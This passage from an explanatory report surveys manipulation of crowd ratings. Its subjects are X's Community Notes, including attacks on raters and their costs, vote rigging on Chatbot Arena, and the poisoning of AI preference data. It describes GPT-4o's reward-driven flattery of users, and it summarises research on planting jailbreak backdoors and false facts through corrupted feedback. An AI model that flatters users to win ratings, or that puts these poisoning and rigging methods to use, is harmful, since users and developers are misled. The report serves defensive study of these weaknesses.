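In March 2026 the Oversight Board said that delays and the small number of published notes raised serious doubts about how well Meta's notes could deal with harmful misinformation. It advised Meta to keep them out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed that its safeguards worked. The Board had not evaluated how well the notes worked in the United States. Laprevotte wrongly attributes the Board's criticism to Meta, writing that the company concluded that the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand abroad.

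In its reply in *Community Notes PAO* (updated in June 2026), Meta agreed to consider the Board's criteria and to take its time over the expansion, but didn't describe notes as slow or easy to manipulate. Three months later it began tests in sixteen Latin American countries, where people can sign up but the public can't yet see any notes. Professional fact-checking continues there for now, and Meta will fully launch the product when it is confident that it works, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what result would count as success.

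### AI writers and human raters

X began letting AI accounts write notes in 2025. People still rate these notes, and the algorithm treats them like any others. R Street compared AI and human note writers from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
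| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings spent per published note | 304 | 908 |

R Street found that AI notes did better than human notes in every main subject category, including politics, where X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. Subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the comparison is uneven, because it sets 24 mostly high-volume AI accounts against a crowd that includes many beginners, and AI writers may choose easier posts within each subject. The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

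The last row matters most for the system's future, because ratings are scarcer than notes. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X rations ratings. An AI writer must pass automatic checks before taking part, and the number of notes it may submit depends on how often its notes succeed. In the paper's June 2026 evaluation, AI notes added to the work of human writers instead of replacing it.

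Eight AI writers nonetheless wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to an investigation by the news site Indicator that Mündges cites. In October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. X once left fact-checking to its users but now writes a large share of the notes, and human ratings are the main check on them.

That check covers only the notes that writers choose to submit. DiResta, who built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms, found that accurate, neutrally worded notes were not always approved. An account whose quota depends on its success rate therefore does better by avoiding subjects on which raters would disagree about a correct note. Researchers have also trained a model to predict contributors' ratings and used it to choose between AI-written notes, so those notes are selected for high predicted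 ratings, much as a chatbot is trained to score well on a reward model.

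## Simulated attacks on Community Notes and the defences they led to

X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so researchers can simulate attacks on a copy of the system. They can't measure an attack's damage from X's records alone, because those don't show which contributors are dishonest or which notes deserved to appear. Results from the simulations differ a good deal, mainly because researchers gave the attacker different goals and switched off different parts of X's defences.

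### Invented raters with known motives

Truong and colleagues simulated both the raters and the notes because real notes have no known correct answers to check decisions against. They gave each note a true helpfulness and position on the scale of viewpoints, gave each rater a true leniency and position, and generated ratings from these values with some noise. Then they ran X's public code on the ratings alone and compared its decisions with the true values. A standard run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X.

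The two main measures are the suppression rate and the pollution rate. Suppression is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and pollution is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. When every rater rated every note, suppression was very low and pollution was 7.0%. With ratings as sparse as X's, suppression was above 40% even when raters were honest, and it passed 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful.

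Many of these mistakes were small. In runs without polarisation or dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared.

Truong and colleagues then made some raters dishonest. These raters judged unhelpful notes normally but reversed their ratings of any note good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters always did this, even without coordinating, suppression and pollution both reached 100%, so no helpful note appeared and every note that did appear was unhelpful.

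Raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the pool. They blocked every helpful note on that side and left the other side almost untouched. The figure is probably higher because they rated the other half of the notes honestly, so each of them did less damage.

The 20% figure also depends on honest raters being unpolarised and choosing which notes to rate without regard to viewpoint. When Truong and colleagues relaxed these assumptions, 5% to 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Attacks became easier whether honest raters stuck to their own side's notes or mostly rated the other side's, as contributors on X tend to do.

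Even 5% of raters would be a large conspiracy on X. The dataset that Truong and colleagues used has 1.15 million raters, so 5% is about 58,000 people and 12% is about 138,000. But they picked the bad raters at random, without favouring the small minority who do most of the rating on X.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, counted about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters had supplied about four fifths of the ratings. The busiest raters were more politically polarised than the rest and kept returning to notes on the same people's posts. When the researchers removed raters from the data and reran X's code, a note's status often depended on a few dozen very active users. This suggests that an attacker who won over the busiest raters would need far fewer than 12%. It doesn't show that those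 raters were dishonest, or whether a note's status was right with or without them.

### Why the filter on bad raters fails

X drops raters who match too few of the final verdicts. In the simulations, this removed nearly all the bad raters when they were rare enough. It stopped working when they made up about 12% of raters, because the verdicts come from a first round of scoring in which the bad raters also vote.

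Suppose honest ratings would produce 71 "helpful" verdicts and 29 "not helpful" ones. A bad rater who calls all 100 notes unhelpful matches 29% of the verdicts, far below the cut-off of 66%, and loses their vote. Now suppose there are enough bad raters to keep 57 of the 71 helpful notes from getting a verdict, but they don't get any helpful notes declared unhelpful. Notes without a verdict don't affect anyone's score, so only 14 helpful and 29 unhelpful verdicts count. The same bad rater now matches 29 of 43 verdicts, or 67%, and keeps their vote.

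Honest raters can fail the same test, and in the one-sided attacks they made up most of the raters the filter removed, even when it also caught many of the bad ones. Switching the filter off made little difference to how well these attacks worked.

Any method that grades raters against an outcome they helped produce, such as Dawid-Skene, has this weakness. Test questions with independently known answers avoid it because bad raters can't change the answers.

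Truong and colleagues suggest focusing the filter on raters who undervalue published notes and watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes published on one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to about 1%, which should be easy to notice. But the algorithm also became worse at classifying notes by side, so X would need a way to do this without the algorithm before it could rely on this signal.

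### Ten ratings and thirty dollars

Promoting one mediocre note takes far fewer accounts than breaking the whole system, and *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number needed. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, so they have an interest in making the system look safe. That makes their account of its weakness more credible and their assurances about its other safeguards somewhat less so.

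X infers each contributor's viewpoint from past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can rate notes differently from each one to make the accounts appear to disagree. If these accounts later support the same note, the formula counts their support as agreement between people with different viewpoints. In a simulation, Selvam and colleagues confirmed that such accounts could spread out over much of the viewpoint scale.

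They then took real notes that were less than two weeks old in January 2025 and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one to X's threshold of 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a starting score below | Accounts limited to the positions reached in the simulation | Accounts anywhere in the range of real raters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X marks these "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
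| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 7.0% figure is better supported than the paper's headline figure of 10.7%, which assumes that an attacker's accounts can reach more extreme positions than they did in the simulation. The attack could not lift any clearly rejected notes over the threshold, and some of the notes just below it may have deserved to appear, since many good notes fall short only because they have too few ratings. With the same approach, a handful of ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold.

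Leaving out a small preparation cost, Selvam and colleagues estimate the price of promoting one note as

cost = votes × accounts per vote × price of an account + votes × price of a vote

An account costs about $3 a month, mostly for the phone number that X requires. A vote takes about ten seconds, worth $0.05 at California's minimum wage. One vote from each of ten accounts therefore costs about $30.50, of which $30 is for the accounts.

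This figure is rough because it includes only one month of upkeep, although accounts must be at least six months old, and omits the time needed to give each account a convincing record. At $0.05 per rating, the records in the simulation would have added about $50 for ten accounts. But an attacker can reuse the accounts on other notes, which lowers the cost per note. Even a few hundred dollars would not deter a company or a political campaign. Accounts make up almost the whole cost, so the best defence is to force the attacker to have more of them.

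### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

In Community Notes, extra support can lower a note's score. Selvam and colleagues found that a "Not Helpful" rating sometimes raises it.

Both effects arise because the formula fits a line through a note's ratings and takes the line's height at position 0, the middle of the scale, as the note's helpfulness. Suppose two raters, at positions −0.6 and −0.4, each give a note 0.5. If we ignore the penalties and the raters' leniency, the best line is flat and the note's helpfulness is 0.50. If a third rater at position −1 then gives the note a 0, the line rises steeply from left to right, and its height at position 0 jumps to 0.93. The line now predicts higher ratings toward the other end of the scale, where nobody has rated the note.

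This requires the existing raters to be close together on one side and the new rater to be further out on the same side. X also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side, so the note in the example couldn't appear anyway. A developer who borrowed the formula without that requirement could end up rewarding an answer because someone disliked it.

### Recomputing the score from solicited ratings

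X could make attacks harder with stricter identity checks, puzzles that block automated voting or a higher threshold. Selvam and colleagues note that each would also shut out honest contributors or delay good notes. They chose a defence based on who asked for the rating.

Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also uses notifications and a special feed to ask some of them to rate particular notes. X now computes a second score from these requested ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the score based on all the ratings, the note does not appear. The check doesn't restrict which notes contributors can rate, so X doesn't lose any ratings.

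Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note. An attacker would then need 1,000 accounts, instead of ten, to expect ten votes on a note, and the accounts would cost $3,000 instead of $30. If the attacker had only ten accounts, the probability that X would pick all ten for a given note would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰.

The factor of 100 is an average. With 1,000 fake accounts, X would pick fewer than ten of them about 46% of the time, so a cautious attacker would want more accounts. The calculation also assumes that swaying the sample takes as many votes as swaying the full set of ratings. If only 15 people in the sample have answered, a few fake votes may be enough, and the true factor would be smaller.

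As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the new check can only block a note, not restore one that attackers have voted down. It would therefore not have helped in the simulations by Truong and colleagues, where the bad raters voted down helpful notes.

The $30.50 estimate covers only the cost of beating the core formula, not X's other defences. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which makes it risky for an attacker to reuse accounts. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings. The rule requiring four "Helpful" ratings from each side is less of an obstacle, since the attacker's accounts already appear to be on both sides. A published note also attracts more raters, who may vote it back down.

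### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

Goyal and colleagues propose a defence that multiplies the helpfulness term in X's formula by a number ρ for each rater. Someone with a ρ of 1 responds to helpfulness as X assumes everyone does, while someone whose ratings are unrelated to helpfulness should get a ρ near 0. Each rater's influence on a note's score is proportional to their ρ.

If half the raters have a ρ of 1.5 and half have 0.5, equal weighting needs 25% more ratings to estimate a note's helpfulness with the same accuracy. In tests on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's formula to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. When the researchers added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores also moved substantially less under the new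 method.

Weighting each rater by 1/variance of their errors, the standard statistical method, would have made matters worse. It gives committed partisans more weight than moderates who judge each note on its merits, because partisans' ratings are easier to predict from their viewpoint and so have smaller errors. In the election data, this weight rose sharply with how extreme a rater was. A developer who rewards consistency in preference labels could make the same mistake by favouring raters who always pick the answer that fits their politics.

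Goyal and colleagues say their method weakens naive attacks but is not strategyproof. Since ρ depends on a rater's whole history, an account that judges most notes sensibly can keep a high weight and use it against one target. The method also measures raters against scores those same raters produced, so a large enough group could shift the standard, as happened with X's filter.

### Publishing by precedent

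The rule that Laprevotte proposes leaves X's rater model in place and changes the test for publication. It describes each note by four numbers from each side of the divide: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number from people far from the centre. One note's evidence beats another's if it has at least as much of everything favourable on both sides and no more opposition on either. The number of ratings counts as favourable. The rule publishes a note if

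1. its evidence beats that of at least five notes X has already published,
2. no note that X rejected beats it,
3. its total support is worth about eight typical ratings or more, and
4. all of this would still be true after one more rating of maximum opposition from either side.

Laprevotte proves that a supporting rating can never make a note lose its approval under this rule. It can under X's formula, because each additional rating raises the total support a note needs by 0.40, so a mildly favourable rating that contributes only 0.2 sets the note back. The new rule also can't reject a note while accepting one with weaker evidence, and a single hostile rating can't undo the comparison with five precedents. But the rule doesn't completely remove the oddity that Selvam and colleagues found, because an unfavourable rating still adds to the number of ratings and so could occasionally help a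 note qualify.

These guarantees assume that raters' estimated viewpoints stay fixed, so they don't cover the attack that Selvam and colleagues studied, in which people rate other notes to make their estimated viewpoints misleading. The guarantees also assume that nobody changes or deletes a rating.

In Laprevotte's replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 105,019, including 75.4% of those that X published. When both published a note, the rule published it first 68.7% of the time, with a median lead of 0.9 hours. The average lead was longer, at 9.3 hours, because X took very long to publish some notes.

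Of the 35,945 notes that only the rule published, X eventually rated 31 "not helpful". Raters shown notes at random by X liked these notes about as much as the ones that only X published (85.8% favourable against 86.5%). If X kept checking the rule's extra notes until their status locked after two weeks, 22,351 of them would stay published, and 91.0% of those raters' verdicts on them were favourable.

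Laprevotte also simulated attacks by accounts with established records. The table compares X's core formula alone with a system that publishes a note if either the formula or the new rule approves it.

| Attack | Accounts | Core formula alone | With the new rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a published note | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| | 10 | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| Getting a pending note published | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
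| | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| | 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% |

Attackers must now make a note fail both tests to remove it, but they can publish one by getting it through the easier test. Laprevotte tried requiring a note to qualify even without one of its strongest supporting ratings. This reduced the success rate of five promoters from 17.7% to 11.9%, but it also cut the additions to 19,927 and the median lead to about ten minutes. A platform that would rather miss a good note than publish a bad one might reasonably keep X's slower rule.

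### Why the estimates differ

| | Truong and colleagues | Selvam and colleagues | Laprevotte's attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Invented | Real, with fake ones added | Real, with fake ones added |
| System under attack | Public code, judged by its two main thresholds | Core formula | Reconstruction of the core formula, with and without the new rule |
| Attacker's aim | Block helpful notes in general or on one side | Mainly to promote one note | Promote or remove one note |
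| Attackers needed | Usually 12–20% of all raters | Fewer than 10 for some notes | 1 for some notes |
| Do other raters react? | No | No | No |

An attack on a single note may take only ten accounts because the attacker can concentrate their votes on it. Ten fake ratings on a note with 50 real ones make up a sixth of the total. The bad raters in the simulations by Truong and colleagues were attacking everything at once, so they needed a similar share, 12%, of all raters on the site.

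Truong and colleagues invented their data, so only they knew the true answers and could say for certain that the algorithm had published a bad note. But their error rates depend on how they designed the raters. They gave each rater a position on a single scale, as X's formula does, and real disagreements are more complicated. Selvam and colleagues used real notes but couldn't tell which of the vulnerable ones were misleading. Laprevotte used the random raters' opinions as a substitute for the truth, which would miss a mistake that most people share. Laprevotte's reconstruction also approves only about 60% of the notes that X's core formula published, so its attack figures are approximate.

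X's additional safeguards and other users' reactions would generally make attacks harder than these figures suggest, though more skilful attackers would find them easier. Selvam and colleagues note that their method for choosing votes was not the best possible, so attacks on some notes might succeed with fewer votes. None of these tests measures how often people attack X this way.

### Assigned and volunteered ratings

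Companies that pay for labels already have the protection that X had to add, because annotators normally rate what the developer gives them. Suppose 4 of 40 annotators secretly agree to favour one company's products, and the developer assigns three annotators at random to each comparison. The group would have a majority on about 2% of comparisons. If annotators could choose their own work, three members of the group could decide any comparison they chose. Random assignment would still leave the group with 10% of all the labels.

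Thumbs-up buttons lack this protection, since users decide when to press them. A developer could copy X's defence by asking randomly chosen users to rate answers and comparing the results with the volunteered ratings. The comparison is harder than on X because many people rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer. The developer could instead compare groups of answers, for example by checking whether answers that recommend a particular brand do much better with volunteers than with the users it asked. To get several ratings of the same answer, the developer would have to show one user's conversation to others, which would require that user's permission.

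## Tests of unreliable and manipulative raters in AI preference data

Annotators who rate only what a developer assigns them can't all choose to rate the same answer, but they often disagree about which answer is better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Labellers in a second group, whose ratings the researchers didn't use for training, agreed with each other 77% of the time. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

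These figures are four years old, and newer ones are hard to find. Lambert notes that very few developers of open models release their human preference data along with the method used to collect it.

### Carelessness or a real difference of view

The same agreement rate can result from labellers' mistakes or from differences of opinion. Suppose every comparison has a better answer and each labeller independently picks it 84% of the time. Two labellers then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. They would also agree 73% of the time if everyone made the same choice on 46% of comparisons and opinion split evenly on the rest, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

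A developer should treat these two cases differently. In the first, taking the majority of three labels instead of using one raises accuracy from 84% to 93%. In the second, extra labels on the divisive comparisons only show which side happened to have more people in the sample.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in real preference data did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. It sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, the style of the answer, refusals to answer, and annotation errors.

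Raters also disagree with themselves. Their preferences drift during and after labelling, as Lambert points out, and depend on how the question is framed. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some inconsistency. With a reward gap of 1, a rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, so someone who judged the same pair twice would repeat their first choice only about 61% of the time. A developer who treats every reversal as carelessness will therefore penalise raters who changed their answer because the two options were close.

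Unclear instructions also cause some of the trouble. Lambert describes a typical labelling contract, worth about $500,000, in which the developer and the vendor narrow down their goals during the first batches and throw away much of that early work.

### A few prolific workers

About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's early data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) suggests that a model trained on data from so few people may learn their individual habits as well as the task. It examined language-understanding datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when they were also given a code identifying the annotator, and they could recognise the most productive annotators from their work. The models often did worse on examples from people who had not contributed to the training data.

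Those workers wrote examples instead of comparing answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for preference labels. A developer can easily run the same test on a reward model by leaving all of one annotator's comparisons out of training and checking how well the model predicts them.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some paid workers use AI to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the share at about 30% among workers given no instructions about AI. The share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made using them harder, for example by disabling copy and paste.

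Both studies are from 2023 and involved writing tasks, where AI saves the most effort. Choosing between two answers takes less time, but it leaves no text for a developer to inspect, so it is hard to tell how many preference labels come from chatbots today.

People who consult the same chatbot make the same mistakes, so the damage would be greater than a few lazy labels. If a third of raters did this and a developer assigned three raters at random to each comparison, at least two of the three would submit the chatbot's answer about 26% of the time, and the developer would record a single AI judgment as a human majority.

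### How many votes it takes to rig a leaderboard

Open voting also lets in people who want a particular result. The best-known open vote on AI answers is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where a user enters a prompt and chooses between answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the names after the vote and ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. According to its *How It Works* page, Arena also shares some of this feedback with developers to help them build better models, so the votes can become reward data.

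Hiding models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite company. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and four universities, found that this gives limited protection. Models differ so much in their wording that, for most of the models tested, simple software could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a chosen model had written an answer.

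The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of the site containing 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for or against one model whenever that model seemed to appear, and otherwise abstained.

| Change in rank | Fake votes | Prompts the attacker had to send |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
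| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes that moved a model into first place are only 0.04% of all the votes on the site. But they add about 3.5% to the 20,071 votes involving that model, which matter most for its score. The third-placed model was harder to move because it already had 77,509 votes.

The attacker needed far more prompts than votes because a given model appeared in only about one battle in 65. At that rate, software that is wrong 5% of the time would mistake other models for the target several times as often as it spotted the real one. The published vote counts are too low to include all those mistaken votes, so they seem to cover only battles in which the target appeared.

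### Making the attack more expensive

Without defences, the researchers put the cost of an attack at about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the target. Arena has always had some defences, so this was never the price of attacking the real site. The researchers proposed raising it in three ways:

- Logins and limits on each account would force an attacker to obtain many accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, for example, 45,000 prompts would take 450 accounts.
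- Rejecting repeated prompts would require new recognition software for each one, at about $2.20 a time. At that price, 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000.
- A statistical test would look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users.

The second defence, anonymity, works poorly against the company that made the model. That company has the most to gain from a higher rank, and it could recognise the model's answers more easily than anyone else, from a hidden watermark or from its own records.

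The third defence caught attackers who voted at random in battles that did not include their target. It failed against those who followed the public ranking in such battles, because their votes looked like everyone else's. The researchers countered with a slightly altered public ranking, so that anyone who copied it could be detected. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less useful to honest readers.

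When the paper appeared in January 2025, Arena already used bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and checks for malicious users. It was also adding logins and puzzles to block automated voting. At the time, it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

### Votes in battles without the target

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most of their prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes in other battles also help, because the Bradley-Terry fit links all the models' scores. If model B ranks just above the target, a loss by B to any third model lowers B's score and may let the target overtake it.

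The main test used a copy of the site with 129 models and assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. With 20,000 votes, an attacker who rigged every battle raised the target model by about 10 places, while one who rigged only the battles that included the target raised it by about 4. These totals count a vote for every battle, so they correspond to the prompts in the table above, not to the fake votes. One target gained 5 or 6 places without appearing in any rigged battle. Another 100,000 votes from honest users reversed only about one place of the gain.

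That target started in 92nd place, far below the leading models. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation in which the attacker had to identify the models. Their strongest method raised the target model by about five places on average, but it required the full voting record, and the simulated site had only 25 models and 23,000 votes. An attacker who knew only the public scores could raise the target by between two and three places.

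They also tested defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical check on voting patterns worked against one of the stronger attacks until attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally. The check then caught only 20% of the attackers, who lost less than 15% of their gain.

Another filter discarded any vote against a model whose earlier scores implied more than a 70% chance of winning. The attackers still gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest votes. If 75% of honest users prefer model A to model B, it deletes the votes of the other 25%, and A appears to win every time. A developer who drops every label that contradicts an existing reward model will likewise train a new one that overestimates how often raters prefer the favored response.

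The top of the ranking can also be very close without any attack. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing just two of 57,477 ratings changed the top-ranked model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The gap between first and second place was therefore too small to take seriously. The researchers searched the whole dataset for the ratings that most affected the result, so any two fake votes wouldn't necessarily have had the same effect.

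### Arena's protections in 2026

Arena no longer describes its defences in its main policy. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* is now marked as out of date. The current policy (Arena, 2026), last updated on 30 April, covers which models qualify and how often they appear, but does not mention bots, logins or fake votes. Arena may be keeping quiet to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders can't tell how much an attack would cost today. The $440 estimate is of little help because it assumes no defences.

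Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like, although unpublished limits may still apply. Votes count only if they are cast before the site reveals the models' names. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking, and Arena may show new models more often than others. New models are probably the easiest targets for manipulation, because they have the fewest honest votes and an attacker encounters them sooner.

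Arena recently made a change that could help against rigging, though it did so for other reasons. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles between two random models, and in May it began counting those votes. These votes resemble solicited ratings because Arena decides when to ask for them. Arena could compare them with votes from people who came to the site to judge models, much as X compares requested and volunteered ratings of notes.

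The new votes had ordinary flaws too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects as part of the Bradley-Terry fit, so that they don't count towards a model's score. In simplified form, the correction for position is

P(user prefers the left answer A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c)

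where c is the advantage of being on the left. If two equally good models meet many times and the left one wins 55% of the battles, c is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Changing the weights of individual users could not have fixed this if most of them shared the bias.

### Money on the ranking

People outside the AI companies now have a reason to rig Arena's votes. On the betting site Polymarket, a bet on which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026 depends on who leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* points out that fake votes would need to survive only until then. Castle sells protection against bots, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously, but the bet's rules do create this incentive.

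One person claimed in an online forum to have made a five-figure profit on such bets by rigging Arena votes. Arena replied that its defences filter out such votes without the voter noticing. Neither side seems to have published enough evidence to settle the matter.

### Winning votes without faking any

A company can also get a better score from honest voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and announced that it would test the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's current policy requires companies that enter a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

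A company can also inflate its score by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best result. If it tests ten equally good versions, the published score will typically be about 1.5 standard errors too high through luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, accused Arena of favouring large companies by allowing private tests and showing their models more often. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed some of the paper's claims and said the site shows the best models more often regardless of who makes them. Arena still allows companies to test several versions, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. These new votes don't share the luck of the private test, so they should gradually correct the error.

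### How thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o a flatterer

The clearest case of user ratings causing harm in a deployed system involved no cheating by raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

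For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on a reward based on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the developer multiplies the second reward by w and adds it to the first, the honest answer scores 1.0 + 0.4w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9w. The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.6, even though every user has rated sincerely.

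OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or work out how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone. It named other possible causes, including ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The thumbs-up data contributed to the problem but may not have been enough to cause it on its own.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because, like the thumbs-up button, it reflected users' liking for agreeable answers.

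OpenAI's mistake was to give all these users together too much weight compared with its other sources of reward. None of the platforms' defences against cheating would have helped, because the users were real people voting once each, without coordination. The flattery would probably have passed a bridging rule too, because people on both sides of a political divide enjoy hearing that they are right.

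### How few bad labels can change a model

Researchers have also deliberately corrupted preference labels in their own copies of models and datasets. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points could lower a model's win rate by 30 points.

A few targeted labels can do more than many random ones because the attacker concentrates them on one subject. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Best-of-Venom* that adding bad comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original dataset was enough to make a model mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably. A person who supplied every comparison about a particular brand would have all the weight on that brand, even if those comparisons made up only 1% of the dataset.

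Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied annotators who try to plant a secret phrase that switches off a model's refusal to give harmful answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, corrupting 0.5% of the data lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the phrase was present. But attackers had to corrupt about 5% before the language model trained with the reward model reliably misbehaved, so reinforcement learning gave some protection against flaws in the reward model.

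Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, may offer less protection against poisoned data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) produced harmful behaviour by poisoning 0.5% of the data under this method, compared with at least 4% for methods based on reinforcement learning. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested more than twenty models and found that larger size did not by itself make them more resistant to poisoning.

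Supplying 5% of the data would take an enormous conspiracy on Community Notes, but not in a small labelling programme. The busiest workers in Anthropic's early data each supplied about 4% on average, and they wrote their own prompts, as Rando and Tramèr's attackers did. One such worker could have supplied most of the data these experiments required. This risk is a better reason to cap each annotator's share than Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everyone.

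Ordinary users might manage something similar. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed that one user with access only to prompts and rating buttons could plant false facts in a model later trained on that feedback, and that the altered answers then reached other users. The experiment assumed that the developer would train on the ratings without catching the attack, so it doesn't show what would happen to a commercial chatbot.

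Most of these experiments treated each corrupted label as final, which gave the attacker an advantage that a careful developer would remove. If three randomly chosen annotators judge every comparison and the majority decides, a lone attacker can change the result only when the other two disagree.

### Collusion among hired annotators

There appears to be no public case of hired annotators organising to steer a model. The closest case is the Mechanical Turk workers who used AI, but they did so individually, to save effort.

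The lack of known cases of collusion among annotators is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Developers keep most of their labels private, and Lambert reports that vendor contracts often restrict them from releasing the data. Outsiders normally never see the annotators' instructions, so they can't check whether a model's behaviour reflects those instructions or something the annotators agreed among themselves. Developers might miss collusion too, because colluding annotators agree so well with each other.

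Annotators rarely gain anything when one answer beats another, so they are more likely to share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, than to conspire to steer the model. A developer can test for that shortcut by including comparisons where the longer answer is clearly wrong.

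## Tests of weighting rules on AI preference data

A developer that finds annotators taking such a shortcut can drop their labels, give those labels less weight or try to correct them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) calls reward models an ideal place to try weighting training data, because preference data is noisy, comes from many sources and often relies on AI judges. Researchers who have tried weighting mostly report better models, but it is less clear that the improvement came from knowing which raters to trust.

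### Learning each rater's reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let the language model grade the raters while it trains. Each rater has a reliability η, the estimated chance that one of their labels is right. For every label, the method then calculates

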